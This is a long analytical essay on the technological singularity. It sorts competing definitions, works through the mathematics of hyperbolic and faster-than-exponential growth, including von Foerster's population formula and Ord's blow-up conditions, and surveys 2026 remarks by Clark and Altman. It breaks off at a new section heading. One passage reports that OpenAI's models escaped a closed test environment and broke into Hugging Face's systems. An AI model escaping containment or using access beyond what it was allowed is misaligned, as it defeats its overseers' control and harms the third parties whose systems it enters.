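# The Singularity as an End-State: Coherence, Stability, Desirability and the Conditions for Sustained Growth

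## The meanings of "singularity", and which of them could be an end-state

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes human life so fast or so deeply that old patterns no longer hold. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, and from physics, where the standard example lies at the centre of a black hole. Since the 1950s, writers on technology have applied it to accelerating progress in general, machines that design better machines, a date beyond which nobody can forecast, and a new kind of society.

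A society could pass through such a turning point, as Britain passed through industrialisation, or it could reach a new condition and stay there. Only the second is an end-state. People who predict a singularity seldom say which they mean, and several of the standard definitions could not describe an end-state.

### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark does not mention thinking machines.

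In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations of Good sometimes leave out.

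Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of minds greater than human ones. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, he compared this event to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In the text that an anthology reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (2013), he considered several routes to superhuman intelligence, including superhuman computers, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and biological enhancement.

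Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist, brought the word to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By 2005 the word could refer to the pace of change, an argument about machines, a limit on foresight or a predicted date.

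### Growth rates, curves and loops

Many of the definitions are claims about the shape of a growth curve, and a few terms make them easier to compare.

A growth rate is the increase over some period divided by the amount at the start. An economy that goes from 100 to 103 in a year has grown at 3%. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time, about 23 years at 3% and under three years at 30%. Economists often take 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute amounts, since 3% of a larger economy is a larger sum, but its rate does not change. If the rate instead rises with the size of the economy, growth is called hyperbolic, and its curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

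Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives the equation for knowledge as X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t), where X is what people know, X′ is the speed at which it grows, r is a constant and K is the most that can be known. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, r(K − X), which shrinks as knowledge nears the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 and the growth rate starts near 10%, knowledge grows at 9.9% a year when 1 unit is known, 5% when 50 are known and 1% when 90 are known. The yearly addition is largest at 50, the inflexion point. An observer who has measured only the early stretch cannot tell this curve from an exponential one, and most arguments from past trends have the same limitation.

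In a feedback loop, the output of a process becomes an input to it, as when better tools help to make still better tools. Technology can feed on itself in this way without its growth running away. Whether growth runs away depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose that 1% more existing knowledge yields 0.5% more discoveries per year. Doubling the stock of knowledge then raises yearly discoveries by only about 41%, so knowledge grows at a falling percentage rate despite the feedback. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it is hyperbolic.

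### Nine definitions

Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and kept the same list in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011). He did not sort them by the kind of thing each refers to, but doing so shows that some have little in common.

| Meaning, with proponents Sandberg names | What it names | What would show that it had happened | Could a society stay in it? |
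|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, John Smart) | A process | Growth rates that rise for decades across many technologies; on a weaker reading, steady exponential growth | While the inputs last |
| Self-improving technology (Flake) | A process | Shorter development times that come from better tools and not from more staff or money | While the loop keeps its strength |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | A process | AI systems that design better successors at shrinking intervals | No: it runs until something stops it |
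| Emergence of superintelligence (Singularity Institute) | An event | A system that outperforms the best people at practically all intellectual work | Only in the world that follows the event |
| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | A limit on knowledge | Competent forecasts that fail across the board, which only hindsight can reveal | No: the horizon moves with the forecaster |
| Phase transition (Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen) | An event that ends in a state | A new level of organisation that people depend on and cannot leave | Yes |
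| Complexity disaster (Sornette, West) | An event | A crisis after which the old pattern of growth does not resume | Only in whatever follows the crisis |
| Inflexion point (the Extropian FAQ, Modis) | An event | Yearly gains that peak and then shrink for good | Not at the point itself, but at the ceiling beyond it |
| Infinite progress (few or none) | A mathematical singularity | Nothing, since no instrument can record an infinite value | No |

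Some of these tests, such as the one for self-improving technology, are harder to apply than they look. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that the gap between new frontier models from the AI company Anthropic fell from 444 days to an average of roughly 60 in 2026. Better tools could explain the change, but so could a larger budget or a decision to release smaller steps more often. Shivam also notes that version numbers are partly marketing.

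The emergence of superintelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with what he calls a linear takeover, an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. People notice small differences in ability near their own level but barely distinguish between levels far below it. A machine that improves at a constant rate therefore seems to them to make little progress for decades, then to pass suddenly through the narrow human range and beyond it.

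A phase transition is the most natural candidate for an end-state, but it is also the definition with the least content so far. The idea is modelled on biology, where single cells combined into organisms, gained a common system of control, specialised, and lost the ability to live alone. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen expects technology to bind humanity into a global superorganism in a similar way. Sandberg objects that this account is largely qualitative, and that without a detailed model of the parts the transition is "undefined".

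Enthusiasts rarely use "singularity" to mean the inflexion point, since that places the singularity at the moment when progress starts to slow. Yet the equation for this meaning includes an explicit end-state, in which knowledge approaches a limit, K, and stays there. Sandberg observes that the singularity would then be a historically very brief transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Infinite progress has no comparable end-state, because a curve that reaches infinity on a given date has no values after that date. Sandberg could find hardly anyone who thought infinite progress plausible, and he regretted that critics dismiss the whole subject because they assume everyone means this.

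He adds two distinctions that apply to every meaning on the list. A singularity might be local, confined to one machine or small group, or global, involving the whole economy. It might also unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A runaway in a single laboratory might not affect output statistics for some time, and output could grow faster for a century without any such runaway.

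### Where the definitions collide

The many meanings of "singularity" are a problem only if they conflict. In a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted opinion into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. He argued that only the core claims are compatible with one another.

The accelerating-change school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The event-horizon school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody could know anything about that future, because predicting what a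 smarter mind would do requires being as smart. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. The intelligence-explosion school's core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because smarter minds can improve the technology further. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process hits physical limits.

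The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. This prediction contradicts the claim that the future after superhuman AI is unpredictable. It also assumes that superhuman designers will work at the pace of human ones, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

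The conflict between smooth curves and a prediction horizon is narrower than it looks. A forecaster can consistently date the horizon while claiming not to know what lies beyond it, but cannot consistently add that what follows will be abundant, peaceful or permanent. Calling the singularity an end-state is a forecast about what comes after it, so anyone who accepts the horizon in its strong form has no basis for saying whether the result would last. The inflexion point and infinite progress contradict each other more plainly, since only the first implies a ceiling, but both fit an early record of rapid growth.

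All of this predates 2007. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, and the contributors could not agree on what they were discussing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims in the essay: near-vertical progress, superintelligence, and unpredictability. If the first two came true and people could still foresee a fair amount, he asked, would that mean there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature? He called this a question about words, but one worth clearing up. He also doubted that there was a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and noted that believing in one would remove any reason to try to steer the future, since nobody could tell where present actions led.

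Bostrom's own forecast was that the people who build the first superintelligence will give it values, and that it will have the power to make the world conform to them. Each plausible set of values therefore defines what he called an attractor, a condition that the world moves towards and settles in. This is an end-state in the full sense, and later writers discuss the same possibility as lock-in. Bostrom's forecast directly contradicts the definition that most of the other contributors started from.

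Hanson expected a wider variety of minds within a century, but he thought this would make the future only somewhat harder to foresee, not impossible. He also thought people had confused a higher level of output with a higher rate of growth. If thinking becomes faster or cheaper, the cost of some kinds of production falls once, and output jumps once. An economy might go from 100 to 120 and then keep growing at the same 3% a year as before. Predicting a permanently higher growth rate requires a further argument. Max More, a philosopher in the same exchange, predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, because any superintelligence would have to work with slower people, firms and machines. Yudkowsky, writing in the same collection, thought the decisive stage could take a fraction of a second and that human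 civilisation would not survive it. Discussions of the "singularity" thus included estimates of its duration that differed by a factor of a billion or more.

The most serious attempt to find what accounts of the singularity have in common came later, in Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). It reported the conclusions of the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had studied the subject since 2009. Accounts disagreed on the singularity's causes and timescale, and even on whether it was an event or a period. Eden conceded that this casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent, but concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth in some measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in history. Superintelligence is ability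 so far above the human range that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

The formula is useful, but part of its unity comes from the word "careful". The complexity disaster and the inflexion point involve no superintelligence, yet both remain in the literature. The linear takeover involves superintelligence without acceleration. Discontinuity is also a broad term, since Eden allows it to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a break in history that lasts decades is hard to distinguish from rapid change. He discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step need not be more important than earlier ones.

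Eden also found that the common formula covers two very different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines arise and may threaten human existence. In the other, people amplify their own minds and bodies and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Two people can therefore agree on the singularity's date and its three ingredients while one means a catastrophe and the other means a great improvement in human life.

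### The word in 2026

Speakers today still do not agree on what "singularity" means. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. In the text he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he told the audience that "the singularity is here", by which he meant that science as a whole, and not just AI, will speed up in the coming years. His evidence was work from 2026 in which AI systems proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses and helped to run laboratory equipment. In Sandberg's terms, this is accelerating change driven by a loop of self-improving technology. The claim is fairly specific and has the merit of being falsifiable.

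Clark also quoted Vinge's description of a point "where our models must be discarded", but he still used a model in his lecture. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he presented an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario by Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. If both figures are in the same prices, that is growth of 43% in four years, or a little over 9% a year. The United States has rarely grown that fast in peacetime, but the rate is less than a third of the 30% a year that usually defines explosive growth. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a news report of the lecture that relays Reuters, uses "singularity" in another sense, to mean the point at which AI development outpaces human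 control.

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine. Shivam quotes the essay's phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Altman distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. He was less guarded on a podcast in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

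Within three days news organisations had explained that sentence in three ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described it as the point at which progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. These meanings correspond roughly to three different rows of the table, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the others.

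Those who disagreed with Altman had their own criteria. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed environment during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this met only half of the requirement, because a real singularity would also involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Shivam quotes, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Bostrom thought it might be impossible for people living through the start of the singularity to tell when it happens.

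That last remark points to a weakness in the gentle version. If daily life still seems normal during the transformation, any new capability can count as a sign of it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. By Eden's formula, neither Clark nor Altman has described a complete singularity, because Clark claims acceleration but leaves superintelligence aside, and Altman's gradual account removes the discontinuity. Both describe a period of change that people are living through. That period becomes an end-state only if the change continues indefinitely or leads to something that lasts indefinitely.

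### What is left to ask

That leaves three kinds of condition that could be end-states. First, growth might continue indefinitely at a constant or rising rate. A society could in principle stay in permanent change, though it sounds odd to call that a state. Second, knowledge and technology might reach a ceiling, leaving a very advanced society that makes no further progress. Third, the world might settle into a new order in which growth no longer matters, such as Heylighen's superorganism or one of Bostrom's attractors.

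We can ask of each meaning of "singularity" whether the idea is coherent, whether the result would last, and whether it would be good. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. A version is coherent if the things it presupposes can all hold together: the growth curve, research that speeds itself up, an economy that keeps pace, and enough energy and materials. A coherent version might still describe a condition that lasts only ten years, because the institutions that support it decay, change comes faster than people can adjust, or a catastrophe ends it.

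Durability does not make an end-state desirable. Bostrom thought it possible for a superintelligence to have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he could not imagine why anyone would build one. The resulting world would be coherent and might well be permanent.

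## When a growth curve runs to infinity, and what that shows

Much of the mathematics behind the word "singularity" concerns curves that go to infinity, though hardly anyone expects progress to become infinite. Researchers have fitted such curves to world population, economic output and the progress of AI, and have read dates off them that sound like forecasts. What we can learn from these dates about an end-state depends on why the curve goes to infinity and what happens to the real quantity before it gets there.

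### One equation

Hyperbolic growth follows from the equation dA/dt = kA^r when r is above 1. A is the amount of something that helps to produce more of itself, such as knowledge, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant r is the elasticity of that speed with respect to A. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r − 1), which is constant if r is 1 and rises with A if r is above 1.

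Moving everything that involves A to one side of the equation gives dA/A^r = k dt. Integrating both sides from the start, when A = 1, gives A = 1/[1 − (r − 1)kt]^(1/(r − 1)) for r above 1. The bracket starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches zero after 1/((r − 1)k) years, when A becomes infinite.

With r = 2 and k = 0.02 a year, this becomes A = 1/(1 − 0.02t). Growth starts at 2% a year, an ordinary rate for an economy. The first doubling takes 25 years, by which time the growth rate has reached 4%. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the second is complete at 37.5 years and the third at 43.75. A becomes infinite at 50 years, about 18 days after the tenth doubling ends. An exponential that stayed at 2% would have grown less than threefold in that time.

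The date at which the curve reaches infinity is very sensitive to r. If growth starts at 2% a year, the curve gets there after 100 years if r is 1.5, after 500 years if r is 1.1, and never if r is 1 or less. These curves are almost impossible to tell apart in the first few years.

### The population that was due to become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to logistic growth. Von Foerster's group thought people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, and larger coalitions might be better at keeping their members alive. So the group let the growth rate rise with population.

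Their best fit put world population at 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with the years raised to the power 0.99, so halving the time left roughly doubles the population. The formula matched historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The forecast depended on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and some commentators took the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

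The formula matched world population fairly well for three decades. It gives about 3.5 billion people for 1974, when the actual population reached 4 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when it reached 5 billion. In 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still above the formula's figure, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. After that, the formula began to overestimate, giving about 6.7 billion for 1999, when the actual population was 6 billion. For a year before the predicted date it gives 179 billion, when there were a little over 8 billion people. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported that the day itself passed uneventfully.

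The acceleration stopped long before this was visible in the population totals. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited by UA.News, puts the peak of the population growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. Growth at its peak was faster than the formula required, so the population rose above the predicted curve, and even after growth slowed, the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. So a total can follow a hyperbola for a generation after the process that produced it has ended.

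Falling mortality had driven much of the earlier population growth. As more children survived, families had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives the United Nations' current projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

The formula was bound to fail even if families had not become smaller. It requires a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left before the population becomes infinite, which means 10% a year in 2016 and 99% a year in late 2025. No human population can double in about a year, because pregnancy lasts nine months and only women can bear children.

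### Why the curve fitted at all

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) sets out his model in three assumptions. Output per person stays at subsistence level because any surplus goes into raising more people. Output depends on technology and the number of workers. Technology improves at a rate proportional to population because more people means more chances of a rare inventor. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, and because better technology supports more people, the population also grows twice as fast, which gives the equation above with r = 2.

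Kremer used population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in line with population. Unlike a fitted curve alone, his model also implies that regions cut off from one another should have progressed at different speeds, with the most populous ahead. This matches the historical order, in which Eurasia with Africa came first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

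The model also shows that the feedback broke when families began spending extra income on something other than more children, because better technology then no longer produced proportionally more inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, called the slowdown the cancellation of the singularity. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, thinks the feedback may have survived in another form, because healthier and better-educated people are each more likely to innovate. That is plausible, but he concedes that such "human potential" is difficult to quantify, and without a measure nobody can check whether it is growing hyperbolically.

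Johansen and Sornette kept the idea of a critical date but moved it to 2052 ± 10. They first fitted a plain power-law curve to population from year 0 to 1998, which gave 2078. Adding waves that get shorter as the date approaches moved the best fit to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They then refitted after removing points from either end of the data or adding a recent one, and took their estimate from the range of results. They excluded one fit, to data ending in 1970, because it disagreed with the rest.

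The "± 10" therefore measures sensitivity to a few data points. It does not cover the choice of formula, which matters more, since their plain fit and their second solution both lie outside the range. They were impressed that world output and share prices gave similar dates. But their fit to the Dow Jones index implied a level of 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020, and the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

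Other fits constrain the date just as loosely. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, which it extrapolates to infinity in 2030. Before 1700, it finds that growth was exponential at first and then slowly accelerated. In *End of the world in 2026?*, an online version of the 1960 model, a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Most of these researchers agree that population growth accelerated for a long time, but they disagree on the date because the early figures are rough and small changes in the exponent change the date a lot.

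### Faster than exponential, without an infinity

AI could supply the link that Kremer's loop lost, since money can be turned into AI researchers without waiting for children to grow up. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models this simply. While humans do the engineering, AI improves exponentially, with an assumed doubling time of 18 months. Once AI matches its engineers, it takes over their job, and r jumps from 1 to 2. If humans start out 100 times ahead, AI in the model catches up in ten years and becomes infinite about two years later.

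He offered the numbers only as an illustration. The result depends entirely on the jump in r, which measurements from the human-led period cannot confirm because many different equations for the later period fit the same early trend. In one variant, where the AI's growth rate depends on the logarithm of its ability, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out exactly where the boundary lies for this variant. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). At ability A, gaining a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this integral is finite, the curve has a mathematical singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition (f must also stay above zero, or growth would stall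 on the way). In the example with r = 2, the integral of 1/(0.02A²) from 1 to infinity is 50, which matches the 50 years found before.

Now let f(A) be A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also grows without limit, though very slowly. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

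Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because there are more colleagues to learn from. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, did not expect a mathematical one. Ord notes that he favoured this form of equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

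As long as growth is continuous, these cases occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Raising log A to any power above 1 is enough to bring back the infinity. The range is much wider when the feedback takes time.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound grows in steps because each round takes time to travel through the air. At 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the growth well enough. The loops that improve AI can take months or years, and nobody can use a new model to build the next one until it exists.

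The result changes completely if growth has to wait for each round to finish. If A in the r = 2 example grows in yearly steps, each adding 0.02A², it is about 18 after 50 years, when the continuous curve reaches infinity. A reaches a million around year 57 and becomes extremely large soon afterwards, but it remains finite in every later year because a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, cannot add up to infinity.

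The only way round this is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Ord turns this into a theorem about the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together over infinitely many rounds, have a finite sum.
- The gains, added together over infinitely many rounds, have no upper limit.

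Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time, even if it is multiplied by 2^A in every round. If the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their sum is finite, and gains as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough for A to reach infinity. The size of each improvement gets most of the attention in arguments about self-improving AI, but it hardly affects whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

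A 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, illustrates the theorem. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4), at which point computing speed is infinite.

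By the twentieth doubling, though, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes. Suppose instead that no generation can take less than three months:

| Doublings completed | Years taken, no floor | Years taken, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.984 | 4.75 |
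| 20 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The two histories are identical up to the fourth doubling. After that, the one with a floor on doubling time grows exponentially, with four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, each year. Computers would be more than 500 million times faster ten years after the start. The floor prevents growth from reaching infinity, but it would make rather little difference to people living through the first five years.

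Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on generation time. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and plan, may take seconds. Better methods of initial training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole and should soon stop producing gains if the rest stays the same. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. His argument also leaves aside how hard each further improvement is to find, which is central to economists' models of research.

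Observations over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the loop. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, its growth is faster than exponential but not necessarily hyperbolic. If the same pattern continues, the measure stays finite at every date.

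### When the infinity belongs to the measure

A growth curve can run to infinity harmlessly. Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures, and a similar measure for an AI system is the number of tasks per mistake. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, or one in 10, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. After five years it gets one in 20 wrong, after nine years one in 100, and after ten years none, so the number of tasks per mistake is infinite.

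That series is a perfect hyperbola. It goes to infinity on a known date, while the thing it measures has only improved in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. The first mathematical descriptions of black holes had an infinity at the edge of the hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and disappears in better ones. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

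A widely used measure of AI resembles time between failures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord argues that if this time horizon became infinite, the system could perfectly complete tasks of any length of the kind METR tests. It could still be poor at learning new things, or at work unlike the tests.

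Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so linear progress in ratings is exponential progress in strength, and people can disagree about which description is more natural. But if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. The infinity disappears only if the new measure has a ceiling, as the percentage of correct answers does. Before treating the date as significant, one should therefore ask whether a measure with a natural maximum would describe the same progress equally well.

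### An explosion with a plateau

Ord combines these limits to sketch how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress at roughly today's pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Growth is faster than exponential only during this period. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Then ability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

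The height of that ceiling is unknown. It might be the best reasoning possible, or the best that the energy of one solar system can support. Progress might also stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Two explosions that began in the same way could therefore end at very different levels. Writers who picture the outcome as a perfectly rational, all-knowing machine assume the highest of these ceilings without arguing for it.

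Growth can be overwhelming even if it never becomes infinite. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Does every accelerating curve seem to end now?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in a 2006 essay that the singularity is always near. From any point on an exponential curve, the recent past looks steep and the distant past looks flat. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a graph of it ending in any year will show half of the total height gained in the final decade. Someone in 1900 would have seen the same picture as someone in 2000, and could also have concluded that they were living at the turning point.

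Kelly is right about exponential growth, but a hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date, regardless of when the observer measures it. In the example with r = 2, the time left is always 1 divided by the growth rate. An observer at year 10 measures growth of 2.5% and expects infinity in 40 years, while an observer at year 40 measures 10% and expects it in 10, so both predict year 50. But if growth is really exponential at 2%, someone who mistakes it for a hyperbola will conclude every year that infinity is 50 years away. This is the exact form of Kelly's objection, and we can test whether it applies by checking whether the predicted date recedes as time passes.

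Population growth passed this test until the 1960s. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Growth has since fallen below 1% a year, so the same calculation now has population becoming infinite more than a century from now, and the date moves further away as growth slows.

Lists of historical milestones are weaker evidence. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) discusses two such lists, which run from the origin of the galaxy or of life to the present. Earlier writers fitted hyperbolas to them that reach infinity in 2029 and 2027. The longer list has 27 entries, with two to four in each tenfold step towards the present, from ten billion years ago to ten years ago. A historian could produce this pattern, with an infinity close to the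 date of writing, just by remembering recent events in more detail and giving each step about the same number of entries. A list like this therefore cannot show that the acceleration is real, though it may be.

### Is every such curve the start of an S-curve?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth processes, wrote "Why the singularity cannot happen". Bellina and colleagues place him among the writers who think growth in a finite system must slow down before it can explode. On this view, a stretch of exponential or hyperbolic growth is only the lower part of an S-curve, such as the logistic curve.

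The S-curve argument is hard to resist as an argument against infinity, and world population is now a good example of it. It is much weaker as an argument against an explosion. Ord replies that a model can fit and explain a long stretch of growth even if it fails before reaching infinity. If ability levels off at a million times its starting point, a hyperbola may describe most of that climb better than an exponential does. Everyone who uses an exponential to model bacteria or savings accepts the same limitation. The S-curve establishes that there is a ceiling, but people disagree about whether it is twice today's level or a million times higher, and settling that requires knowing what the particular limit is.

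S-curves can also follow one another, with each technology levelling off as the next takes over. Heylighen observes that if each curve is steeper and shorter than the last, the series can still converge on a singularity. A well-known model of innovation cycles in cities has the same structure. Ord's theorem applies to these chains as well, because each S-curve is one round of a loop. The series reaches infinity only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough, which can't happen if each new technology needs at least a few months to spread.

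### What the date says about an end-state

A hyperbola cannot describe a society's state after the date when it reaches infinity. In the example with r = 2, the formula for year 60 gives A = 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5, and a society cannot have a negative amount of knowledge. The date of the infinity shows only that the equation must have stopped applying by then.

Hyperbolic growth cannot be an end-state, because the curve reaches infinity at a finite date and cannot continue past it. Exponential growth could mathematically continue forever, as could the faster growth that Ord found below the threshold for reaching infinity in finite time, but whether the world could support either is a separate question.

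Bellina and colleagues warn against treating the date even as a deadline for the end of the old pattern. They show that step-by-step versions of the population and milestone models continue past their supposed singularities, just as the yearly version of the example passed year 50 at a value of 18 with no change in its rule. The equations leave out the things that do end a growth pattern, such as a shortage of some resource or a change in family size. Population growth began to slow more than sixty years before its date, for reasons that nobody could have found in the formula.

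Johansen and Sornette accept that growth will not become infinite and treat the infinity in the curve as a sign of a change of regime. They count the slowdown in population growth as the beginning of that change, which makes the claim hard to refute, since continued acceleration would have supported it too. They suggest several things that might follow, including a severe recession with the rich in walled enclaves, an industry in balance with nature, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, with a new acceleration towards another singularity some centuries later. The curve is equally compatible with all four, although the first is a collapse, the next two could be lasting conditions, and the last is another period of change.

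## Whether research can keep speeding itself up

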